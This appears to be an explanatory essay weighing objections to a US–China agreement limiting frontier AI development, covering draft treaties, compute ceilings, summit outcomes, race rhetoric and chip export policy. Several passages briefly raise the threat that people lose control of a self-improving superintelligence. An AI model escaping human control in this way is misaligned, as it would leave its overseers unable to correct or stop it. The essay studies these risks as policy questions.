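# Is US–China mutual AI restraint naive or self-defeating? The objections and the replies

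## What is mutual AI restraint, and why is it called naive?

Mutual AI restraint is a proposal that the United States and China both limit their development of advanced artificial intelligence at the same time, each on the condition that the other complies. Most of the companies that build the strongest AI models are in these two countries. People who favour such limits fear that AI will become dangerous before anyone knows how to control it, and they doubt that either country will slow down alone. Critics call the idea naive about China, or self-defeating. They include US officials, China specialists and realist scholars of international relations, who hold that states can rely only on themselves for their safety. The issue became part of summit diplomacy in 2026, when AI came up at three meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

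In a unilateral pause, by contrast, one country halts or slows its own work whatever the other does. This would probably gain little time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a US pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to build AI much smarter than people, and their paper contains a full draft treaty. They think a deal between only the US and China would also be temporary, lasting perhaps a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. Mutual restraint removes the problem of a rival who carries on regardless, but it raises the questions of whether the rival will sign, whether it will comply, and how anyone would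 know.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general AI models at a given time. *Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run these models, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, so that progress can accelerate. *Verification* is how each party checks that the other is keeping an agreement.

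Researchers use *superintelligence* to mean AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, which nobody has built. But since September 2026, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, so an "SI incident" in a White House document can be a mishap with an ordinary commercial model.

### From a hotline to a halt

Restraint comes in degrees, and an objection that is fatal to a strong agreement may hardly touch a weak one.

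The weakest arrangement is an incident hotline, which restrains nothing but lets each government warn the other when an AI system does something dangerous, so that neither mistakes an accident for an attack. The precedent is the line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it to prevent miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, according to War on the Rocks (2026), a national-security publication. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the US broadcaster VOA that to set up an AI hotline, both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to VOA that an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that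 shuts down a hospital, for example, would qualify.

Governments might also reach agreements that go further than a hotline. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, ranked such agreements by difficulty in a September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report, summarises the ranking. The easiest would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons or letting users make them. The next would be a shared promise to check each new model for cyber and biological dangers before release, perhaps with an international standards organisation in charge. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder. The hardest would be "full pacing", or even a pause, under which governments would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

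Amodei argues for the speed limit on the grounds that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would make each side give up little strategic advantage and may improve safety a lot. He compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country with its deterrent. The comparison is fair for the logic of a cap, but it is weaker than it looks in two ways. First, satellites could count missile silos, but they can't measure the pace of research inside a company. Second, a speed limit constrains both sides equally only if both are close to the point where AI can do the research. A country still well short of that point gives up nothing for now by signing.

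MIRI's draft treaty is at the far end of the range, since Scher and colleagues intend it to last for decades if necessary. Its main instrument is a ceiling on training, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Governments would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ to train gpt-oss-120B, so developers in both countries had already exceeded the ceiling by 2025. Under the treaty, people could keep using today's AI, but developers could not train bigger successors.

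A limit on compute also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. The draft therefore bans research that leads toward superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing AI chips, and the parties would gather these into monitored facilities and track new ones as they are made. They would check on research through interviews, whistleblowers and other methods. Chips are easier to monitor than research, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised processors, while one person can carry an algorithmic idea in their head. Scher and colleagues themselves write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

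### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have stayed near the bottom of this range. Under Joe Biden, officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 for a first dialogue on AI, and later that year Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks, calls the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by then. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

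At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume official dialogue on AI. The two leading AI powers had by then gone two years without one, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds remarkable given the pace of the technology. The first session took place in September as part of trade talks, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

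Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments' statements, both printed in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue", but both describe its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. War on the Rocks classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They are not arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain AI innovation in either country.

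Before the summit, Trump wrote that he would like to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. Xi was more guarded at the White House, where he spoke of keeping the development of AI under human control. That wording would allow a limit on development but does not commit anyone to one.

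US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added some detail in a speech on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned in the speech against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. The exchange he described is closest to the second step on Amodei's list, though telling a rival how one tests is much less than promising to test.

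Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. He added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, the US government tightened China's access to advanced chips.

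It is hard to say how firm the Shenzhen understanding is. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Press coverage up to that date also does not describe a separate November round of the dialogue. The leaders' fourth meeting of the year is in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne lists tariffs as the unfinished business for it.

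None of this limits AI development. The Shenzhen understanding comes closest to a restriction, but it covers how armed forces use AI, regardless of how capable the AI is. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to as much as the relationship can bear, VOA reported. He may be right, but there is no public record of either leader asking the other to accept a limit on development, or of either refusing one.

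### Five claims behind one word

"Naive" is a single word for several different complaints. Pulled apart, the charge against mutual restraint contains at least these:

Claim 1: China would not agree to limit its AI development.

Claim 2: China would sign an agreement and then cheat.

Claim 3: China would use the talks to catch up, whether or not it ever signed.

Claim 4: Even an honest deal, which both sides kept, would shift power from the United States to China.

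Claim 5: The deal would favour authoritarian states over democracies.

Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay is the most recent evidence for claim 1. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" and had asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded by speaking of "fearmongering", and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". This is fairly good evidence that Beijing dislikes restraint on terms that lock in an American lead, but much weaker evidence about how it would see other terms. War on the Rocks gives a more general reason for doubt, which is that great powers are likely to be reluctant to accept any constraint on AI because nobody knows what military advantages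 it will bring. That reason applies to Washington as much as to Beijing. Trump, for instance, called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

In support of claim 2, critics can point out that the same chips and models have both civilian and military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect and leaves both governments unwilling to disclose what they have. Scher and colleagues accept that the two governments distrust each other, so they build their draft around verification.

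Claim 3 does not depend on a treaty. In September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and the technique common. If the agencies are right, some Chinese companies already use access to American AI to close the gap, and a critic can reasonably ask what they would do with more access. Scher and colleagues concede part of this point by listing leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

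They concede claim 4 almost outright, accepting that the United States would give up its technological lead. A shared limit stops the country that is ahead and lets the one behind catch up, even if both act in good faith. On claim 5, they grant that their agreement opens some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think it opens fewer than the present course does. Claims 4 and 5 are easy to confuse because China is both the rival and an authoritarian state. The claims are distinct, since a democratic China would still gain relative power, as claim 4 says, but claim 5 would no longer apply.

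Critics who call a policy of mutual restraint naive mean that its supporters misjudge what Beijing wants or what it would do after signing. Claims 1 to 3 are objections of this kind. A policy is self-defeating if it produces the danger it was meant to avoid, which can happen even when its supporters have judged Beijing correctly. Claims 4 and 5 fall into this second group, as does claim 2 if the cheating succeeds.

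The claims do not form a single case, because some of them contradict each other. China cannot both refuse to sign an agreement and cheat on it after signing, and claim 4 assumes that China complies. Critics can reasonably hold the claims as fallbacks (Beijing will refuse; if it signs, it will cheat; if it complies, the US loses anyway), but each fallback then needs its own evidence. A long history of Chinese violations, if someone documented one, would not support claim 4.

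Critics who call restraint "self-defeating" also have to show more than that it has serious drawbacks. MIRI wants a treaty to prevent a superintelligence that nobody controls. If the treaty prevented that but the United States lost its lead, many Americans might reject it for that reason, but it would have achieved its purpose. Critics have to show that losing the lead would bring the original danger back, for instance because a cheater would secretly build the same system with less care. They could instead argue that Chinese dominance was always the greater danger, but that is a disagreement about what to fear most and has little to do with naivety. Amodei fears both dangers, which is presumably why he calls for cooperation with Beijing and chip restrictions against it in the same essay.

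## What do US officials mean by winning the AI race?

Most objections to mutual restraint rest on the idea that AI is a race the United States must win. US officials have promoted this idea for years, but they have used "winning" to mean very different things: building the first AI that matches people at every mental task, keeping a military edge, selling the most chips and software, or being ahead today. The difference matters because a shared limit on AI development would mean giving up some of these goals but would barely affect others.

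### From keeping a lead to winning a race

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body Congress had set up, warned that America's technological predominance, "the backbone of its economic and military power", was under threat. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the warning. The commissioners feared losing a lead, and keeping a lead is a goal with no end point. They wanted a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

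The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, treats winning as building artificial general intelligence, or AGI, before China does. In November 2024, its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover", and brought up the space race and the Apollo programme.

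Neither commission makes policy, but officials in the Biden administration had held similar views. Transformer describes how the idea spread in Washington after ChatGPT's release that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a lasting "decisive strategic advantage". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that Biden, in his farewell address in January 2025, asked for safeguards on AI and insisted that America, not China, must lead its development.

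The Trump administration continued to describe AI as a race but was less clear about what winning would mean. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance raised a commercial concern, warning that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*. By May, he was worried about national subjection. In a New York Times interview that month, he considered a pause for safety but feared that if China didn't pause too, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes this remark among its examples of race talk.

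In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page says the US is in a race for "global dominance" because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and security benefits. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, gave the plainest definition of victory, quoted by Transformer: "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." By that definition, the race is for market share. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", whereas the 2024 commissioners had treated AGI as the finish line. The plan nevertheless compares the contest to the space race, and in it Trump demands "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

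Other officials mean military power. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to build AI into various systems, arguing that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins". Energy Secretary Chris Wright said at a White House event in March 2026 that the country leading in AI would become the pre-eminent military power, according to National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*. A military lead can be large or small, and the other side can narrow it later.

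### Whoever wins, wins

In his 2026 remarks, Trump seldom specifies what the winner would gain. "I really think whoever's number one is going to really win the race," he told CNBC in July, adding that the United States was already "substantially number one" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for slower development, Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins". He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). Later that month he promised to encourage the technology rather than restrain it, and said that the race could have a winner and a loser but nobody in second place. The Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets notes in *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026) that he gave no time frame or conditions for the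 race.

Trump uses "winning" to mean both being ahead now and achieving some final result. A football team can lead at half-time and still lose, or fall behind and recover. Treating the current lead as the final result makes any loss of that lead look like permanent defeat.

Bessent, who manages relations with China on AI, put it more starkly on 8 September: "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." If China pulled away, he added, "nothing else would matter". He was speaking at an event held by the conservative outlet Breitbart, and Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. He also said that "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Since he was probably trying to persuade those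 critics, such lines may not reflect a considered position on arms control.

By November both men sounded more moderate. In a CBS *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on the 8th, Trump said he didn't "mind guardrails" and would work with Democrats on them. But he would not accept rules that put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no guardrails, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He estimated that China was about a year behind, and said the winner would gain enormous power and the United States would give up a great source of revenue if it lost, according to Arab 48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026).

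That is a considerable retreat from September. A "deep" second place implies that there are shallower ones, and a president who accepts some guardrails thinks some limits are tolerable. How many he would accept is unclear. Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, points out that Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and remarks that the only guardrails Trump doesn't mind are those nobody has written yet. Trump also told his interviewer, Ross Douthat, that whatever Xi says is law in China. He was contrasting Xi's position with his own, but the remark supports the case for a deal, since it implies that Xi could make Chinese companies obey a limit he agreed to.

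Two days after the broadcast, Bessent gave the speech in which he warned against illusions about China. He also said that the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the two countries could reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", The Straits Times reported. These remarks are hard to fit with the belief that nothing else matters after the race, because a government that believed this would have little reason to swap testing methods with its opponent.

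### The argument laid out

None of these officials has set out the case against limits in full. Put together, their remarks suggest something like this:

Premise 1: AI development has a finish line, which one country will reach before the other.

Premise 2: The country that reaches it first gains lasting dominance.

Premise 3: If the United States accepts a limit on its AI development, China will get there first.

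Premise 4: Losing to China would be worse than the dangers that a limit could avert.

Conclusion: The United States should accept no limit.

Officials rarely state premise 4, but the argument fails without it, because the first three premises show only that a limit has a downside. Hegseth comes closest to stating it, in a line that Arbel and Tokson quote: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Trump mostly avoids the comparison by playing down the danger. He called the idea of AI taking over "a hoax" in September, and told CBS that the risks were manageable.

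Premise 3 is plausible if the United States slows down alone, but much less so if China accepts the same limit. Whether the race has a finish line depends on which contest the speaker means. Competition for market share has none, because companies overtake each other and customers switch suppliers. A country could also stop training larger models and still sell the ones it has. Military advantage has no finish line either, since each side has to keep renewing it. Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the comparison with the space race fails because that race ended with a flag on the Moon, and the competition over AI has no such endpoint.

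Arbel and Tokson's best evidence is how quickly competitors can reproduce an advance. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods. But the release showed that the approach worked, and China's DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, and attribute them to factories and know-how that are hard to copy. That explanation is fair, and together with the single example of o1 and R1, it makes a permanent lead in software look unlikely. But it doesn't show that a short lead would be harmless.

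Only the race to superintelligence has anything like a finish line. If AI began to improve itself, a lead of a few months might grow until the other side could never catch up. Arbel and Tokson treat this as the best case for a durable lead, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to hinder it. Premises 1 and 2 are therefore strongest in the scenario that Krishnan dismissed as a distraction.

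Premise 4 is also weakest here. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race of this kind carries three dangers: China might win it, the fear of losing might start a war, and people might lose control of the superintelligence. In the last case, the country that finished first would have won nothing. An official who relies on a decisive finish therefore has to explain why whoever builds the system would stay in control of it. Trump suggested that winning would help deal with the risks but did not explain how.

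The argument is more persuasive in a weaker form that does not assume the race has a finish line. In this version, a lead in AI brings money and military strength, so the United States should give up as little of that lead as possible. Most strategists would accept this. But it supports only a preference for limits that give up less of the lead, so an official who holds this view has to look at the terms of a deal before rejecting it.

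### Chips for the other runner

The administration's chip policy is a better guide to its beliefs than any slogan. Officials who accepted all four premises would keep every advanced chip away from China, because a shortage of compute is one of the main constraints on Chinese developers. Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that the United States had a substantial lead in advanced chips and that keeping them from other countries was "very important", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

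By then the administration had given Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, an exemption to sell its H200 to China. Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a Chinese news report, calls the exemption rare in an otherwise strict policy. The H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but developers can train large models on it.

Sacks had defended such sales by arguing that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to build its own. Selling chips to China helps the US win if winning means that the world runs on American technology, but it helps China if winning means reaching superintelligence first. The exemption is therefore fairly good evidence that officials were treating winning as a matter of market share, at least in this decision. It isn't proof, because they may have judged that the H200 would still leave China safely behind, wanted the revenue,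 or been making a concession in trade talks.

The Commerce Department moved in the opposite direction on 16 November, when it published a rule on data centres outside the United States. Earlier controls covered chip shipments, and Chinese companies could get round them by renting computing power in a third country. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives companies headquartered in China, or in about twenty other places, access to computing power above a set limit. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also covers chips already installed, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, so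 a data centre that later starts renting to a Chinese company may need permission to continue.

The threshold is low by the standards of frontier AI. If each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that, 750 chips would need about five months to match the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues cite for DeepSeek's R1. A Chinese company that wanted to train a newer and larger model on rented chips would have to go well past the threshold.

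Officials will review licence applications case by case rather than ban exports outright, however, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), which describes the rule as the administration's most significant step so far on AI exports. The rule also formally repeals an unenforced Biden-era regulation, including its control on the export of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy of it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists that change among the details. A government that expected the next model to determine the course of the century would presumably care about copies leaving the country, though it could guard them in other ways.

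The chip decisions look like attempts to manage a lead. Washington sells some chips, withholds others, and reserves the right to change these decisions. Different officials may have won different arguments, so the decisions shouldn't be read as a single plan. But they are hard to reconcile with a belief that the first country to reach some threshold gains everything. A government that already decides how much of its lead to give up through chip sales could also consider giving up some of it in a negotiated agreement.

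### Does talk of a race create the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a US–China race towards decisive advantage was largely an American invention, but could become true because people act on it. Transformer's article draws on a later paper he wrote with the article's author, and quotes his warning that "The world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction." *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

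International relations scholars call this mechanism a security dilemma. One state arms itself for protection, its rival takes this as preparation for attack and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. In the case of AI, American officials announce that they are racing for dominance, Chinese planners who had been focused mainly on factories and economic growth conclude that they must respond, and Washington then treats their spending as proof of the race. Arbel and Tokson argue that race talk can create a security dilemma in this way where there might otherwise have been ordinary competition.

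There is a little evidence for this. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the Action Plan came out, and heard a Chinese participant say that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In 2026 Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, said that China was committed to AI leadership because it would never allow any country to achieve dominance in AI. Neither was speaking for the government. According to Transformer, China's main AI blueprint never mentions AGI. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

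The claim that the rhetoric creates the race is harder to establish. China announced its ambition to lead in AI in 2017, before most of the American speeches. Since 2022 the United States has also restricted China's access to advanced chips, which would give Beijing a reason to build its own even without the rhetoric. The rhetoric and the controls came at the same time, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed to the race.

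Critics have a stronger case about the domestic effects of race talk. Companies have invoked China to oppose regulation and to ask for public money. The New Yorker, as cited by Transformer, reported that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Such self-interested warnings may be correct, but they are poor evidence of what Beijing intends.

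If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China isn't racing to superintelligence, mutual restraint is easier than its critics suppose, because China would give up little by promising not to build it. That opportunity may be disappearing if American policy has changed minds in Beijing since 2025.

US officials have a good answer to much of this, and it doesn't depend on the race having an end. In his June speech, Bessent said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that the United States therefore had to keep its lead. On this view, a China that was well ahead would have no reason to accept limits proposed by the United States, so Americans who want an agreement should want their companies to stay ahead until there is one.

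The argument is plausible, but nobody knows whether China would have agreed to talk about AI if the United States hadn't been ahead, because it was ahead throughout the period in which the two governments talked. A large lead can also make agreement harder, since a country that is well behind has reason to fear that a limit would keep it there. The Soviet Union signed its first treaty limiting long-range missiles in 1972, when it had roughly caught up with the United States in numbers.

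Leverage is also useful only if its owner is prepared to use it. If Washington will never give up any of its lead, Beijing gains nothing by offering restraint, and the lead can bring about talks but not an agreement on limits. Trump's November remarks leave slightly more room for one. He would presumably dislike a common ceiling that let China draw level, but it would not put the US in "a deep second position".

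## Do the objections describe a mutual agreement or a unilateral pause?

Bessent argued against a unilateral pause when he said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Vance did too when he worried about what would happen if China didn't also pause. Supporters of mutual restraint complain that critics constantly respond to proposals for a deal binding both countries by explaining why America would be foolish to stop by itself.

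*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue that Scott Alexander published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, is the sharpest version of the complaint. A character called Supporter proposes talks with China about a pause that each side could monitor. Opponent answers that a unilateral pause would let China win. Supporter then suggests better objections, such as that China might refuse, or might sign and secretly cheat, but Opponent keeps returning to the unilateral pause.

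Under Supporter's own proposal, the two governments would build the means to monitor each other's data centres. They would agree on a red line that would start the pause, and on green lines, the methods of controlling AI they would want to see before ending it. Developers would slow the training of new models, but people could keep using existing ones. Supporter concedes that Beijing might not agree, but argues that the country that is behind has more reason to want a pause.

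Alexander wrote both sides of the dialogue, so he could make the other side as dense as he liked, and his readers disagreed about whether he had been fair. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one wrote that discussions with Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen had gone almost exactly like the dialogue, while another called it the worst straw man they had ever read. The published arguments of advocates and critics are better evidence than the dialogue.

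### What the advocates asked for

Alexander quotes three advocates. PauseAI, which he describes as the biggest activist group in the area, is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", and adds that China must sign it too. Eliezer Yudkowsky says in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, that he doesn't want one country to stop and fall behind. He wants major powers to declare themselves willing to halt, with enough of them willing that none loses by halting. David Krueger, who gave the keynote at a round of pause protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

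None of the three asks the United States to stop while China continues. PauseAI's word "primarily" does allow for other approaches, and Krueger's sequence starts with companies, before any government has signed anything.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, shows the kind of agreement they have in mind. Its training ceiling and monitored chip facilities are much the same as those in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and would bind every party. A simple majority of an international agency's fifteen-member council could approve an inspection of a suspected violation, so neither Washington nor Beijing could block one alone. Countries that stayed out could not have AI chips capable of leading to superintelligence, and the parties would help to stop them from building it. Critics could object to so harsh a treaty on many grounds, but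 it would hardly leave a rival free to race ahead.

One of Alexander's readers gave a better reason for suspicion. People who think superintelligence will kill everyone, whoever builds it, have little reason to care which country is first, so they might say they want a mutual pause but settle for a unilateral one. That inference is reasonable, but the same belief also gives them a reason to insist that China sign. They would expect a Chinese superintelligence to kill Americans too, so a pause by the US alone would only delay the disaster.

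### Two replies from September

Two articles published in the week after Amodei's essay illustrate the objection. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, mentions his call for "cooperation with China", so its editors knew that the proposal included Beijing. It still concludes that the proposal would mean "ceding the American edge". This amounts to asserting that the United States would lose its lead even under a shared limit, which is different from the mistake that Alexander mocked. The assertion may well be right, but the editorial doesn't argue for it.

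They also endorse a comparison between Amodei and Robert Oppenheimer, who told President Truman in 1945 that he had blood on his hands and wanted atomic energy under international control. Truman called him a "crybaby scientist". But Oppenheimer's proposal was also international, and Truman's own government proposed international control the following year.

Stranger still, the editors agree with Sacks that if the AI companies are so worried, they should stop without asking permission. A company that did so would be pausing unilaterally while its rivals continued. Sacks seems to think customers would reward it for a more reliable product, in which case a little unilateral restraint would be good for the company and would give nothing away to anyone else.

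Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, comes closer to Alexander's Opponent. He thinks the AI race can be won either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Evaluators inside laboratories, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model don't fit with open weights, and China already leads in open-weight models. Users downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months.

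That is a serious objection to rules for American companies alone. It is much weaker against a rule that covers both countries, because Qwen's developers would have to obey it too, and they have more to lose. The objection that the United States would lose the race to superintelligence is also weaker against a shared halt, because China would have to cheat to get there first.

Two articles are too few to show how common the confusion is, but they do show that it isn't universal, since one of the critics recognized that the restraint would be mutual and still objected to it.

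### Restraint that did not wait for China

Critics could also point to real cases of one-sided restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 without any agreement with China. OpenAI had found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The company stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests (Rodriguez 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). OpenAI says it restarted that run on 28 August, and that it also paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for deployment.

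These interruptions were short, and the company could end them whenever it chose. Rodriguez says OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe. She blames competition, since every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win over customers and researchers. The episode gives some support to both sides, because a company stopped alone without giving China the lead, but it stopped only briefly and had strong reasons not to stop for longer.

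The first step in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is for each frontier company to admit independent evaluators, who would check whether it follows its own safety practices. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic committed to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that evaluators have received all the access the companies promised. Even with full access, evaluators would not slow AI development by themselves, though they would make it easier to check whether companies kept a later promise to slow down.

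In Amodei's second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and a limit on how fast unchecked AI progress may go, with governments helping where the law is an obstacle. China joins only at the third step, though Amodei writes that the steps need not happen strictly in order. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines American legislation that would include "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic was already taking voluntary steps towards it. A critic would be right to call these measures one-sided.

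Amodei argues that the United States can accept a slowdown in its own AI development if it also holds China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he doesn't want American companies to slow down alone while Chinese laboratories advance. For that reason, he also asks for chip restrictions in his essay. He hopes that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits.

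Whether the lead is big enough is an empirical question. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, puts China six or seven months behind, but thirteen or fourteen if it could not follow American work closely. Chinese developers save effort by learning from American models and from methods that American companies have already proved, so they would have less to learn from if American companies slowed down. Suppose this help is worth six months of progress, and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese companies then lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change.

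ChinaTalk concludes that the United States does not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate AI. That is plausible for a modest slowdown. But Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, and two years is longer than even the larger estimate of the US lead. A delay that long would probably let China pull ahead unless China also slowed down or export controls greatly widened the gap.

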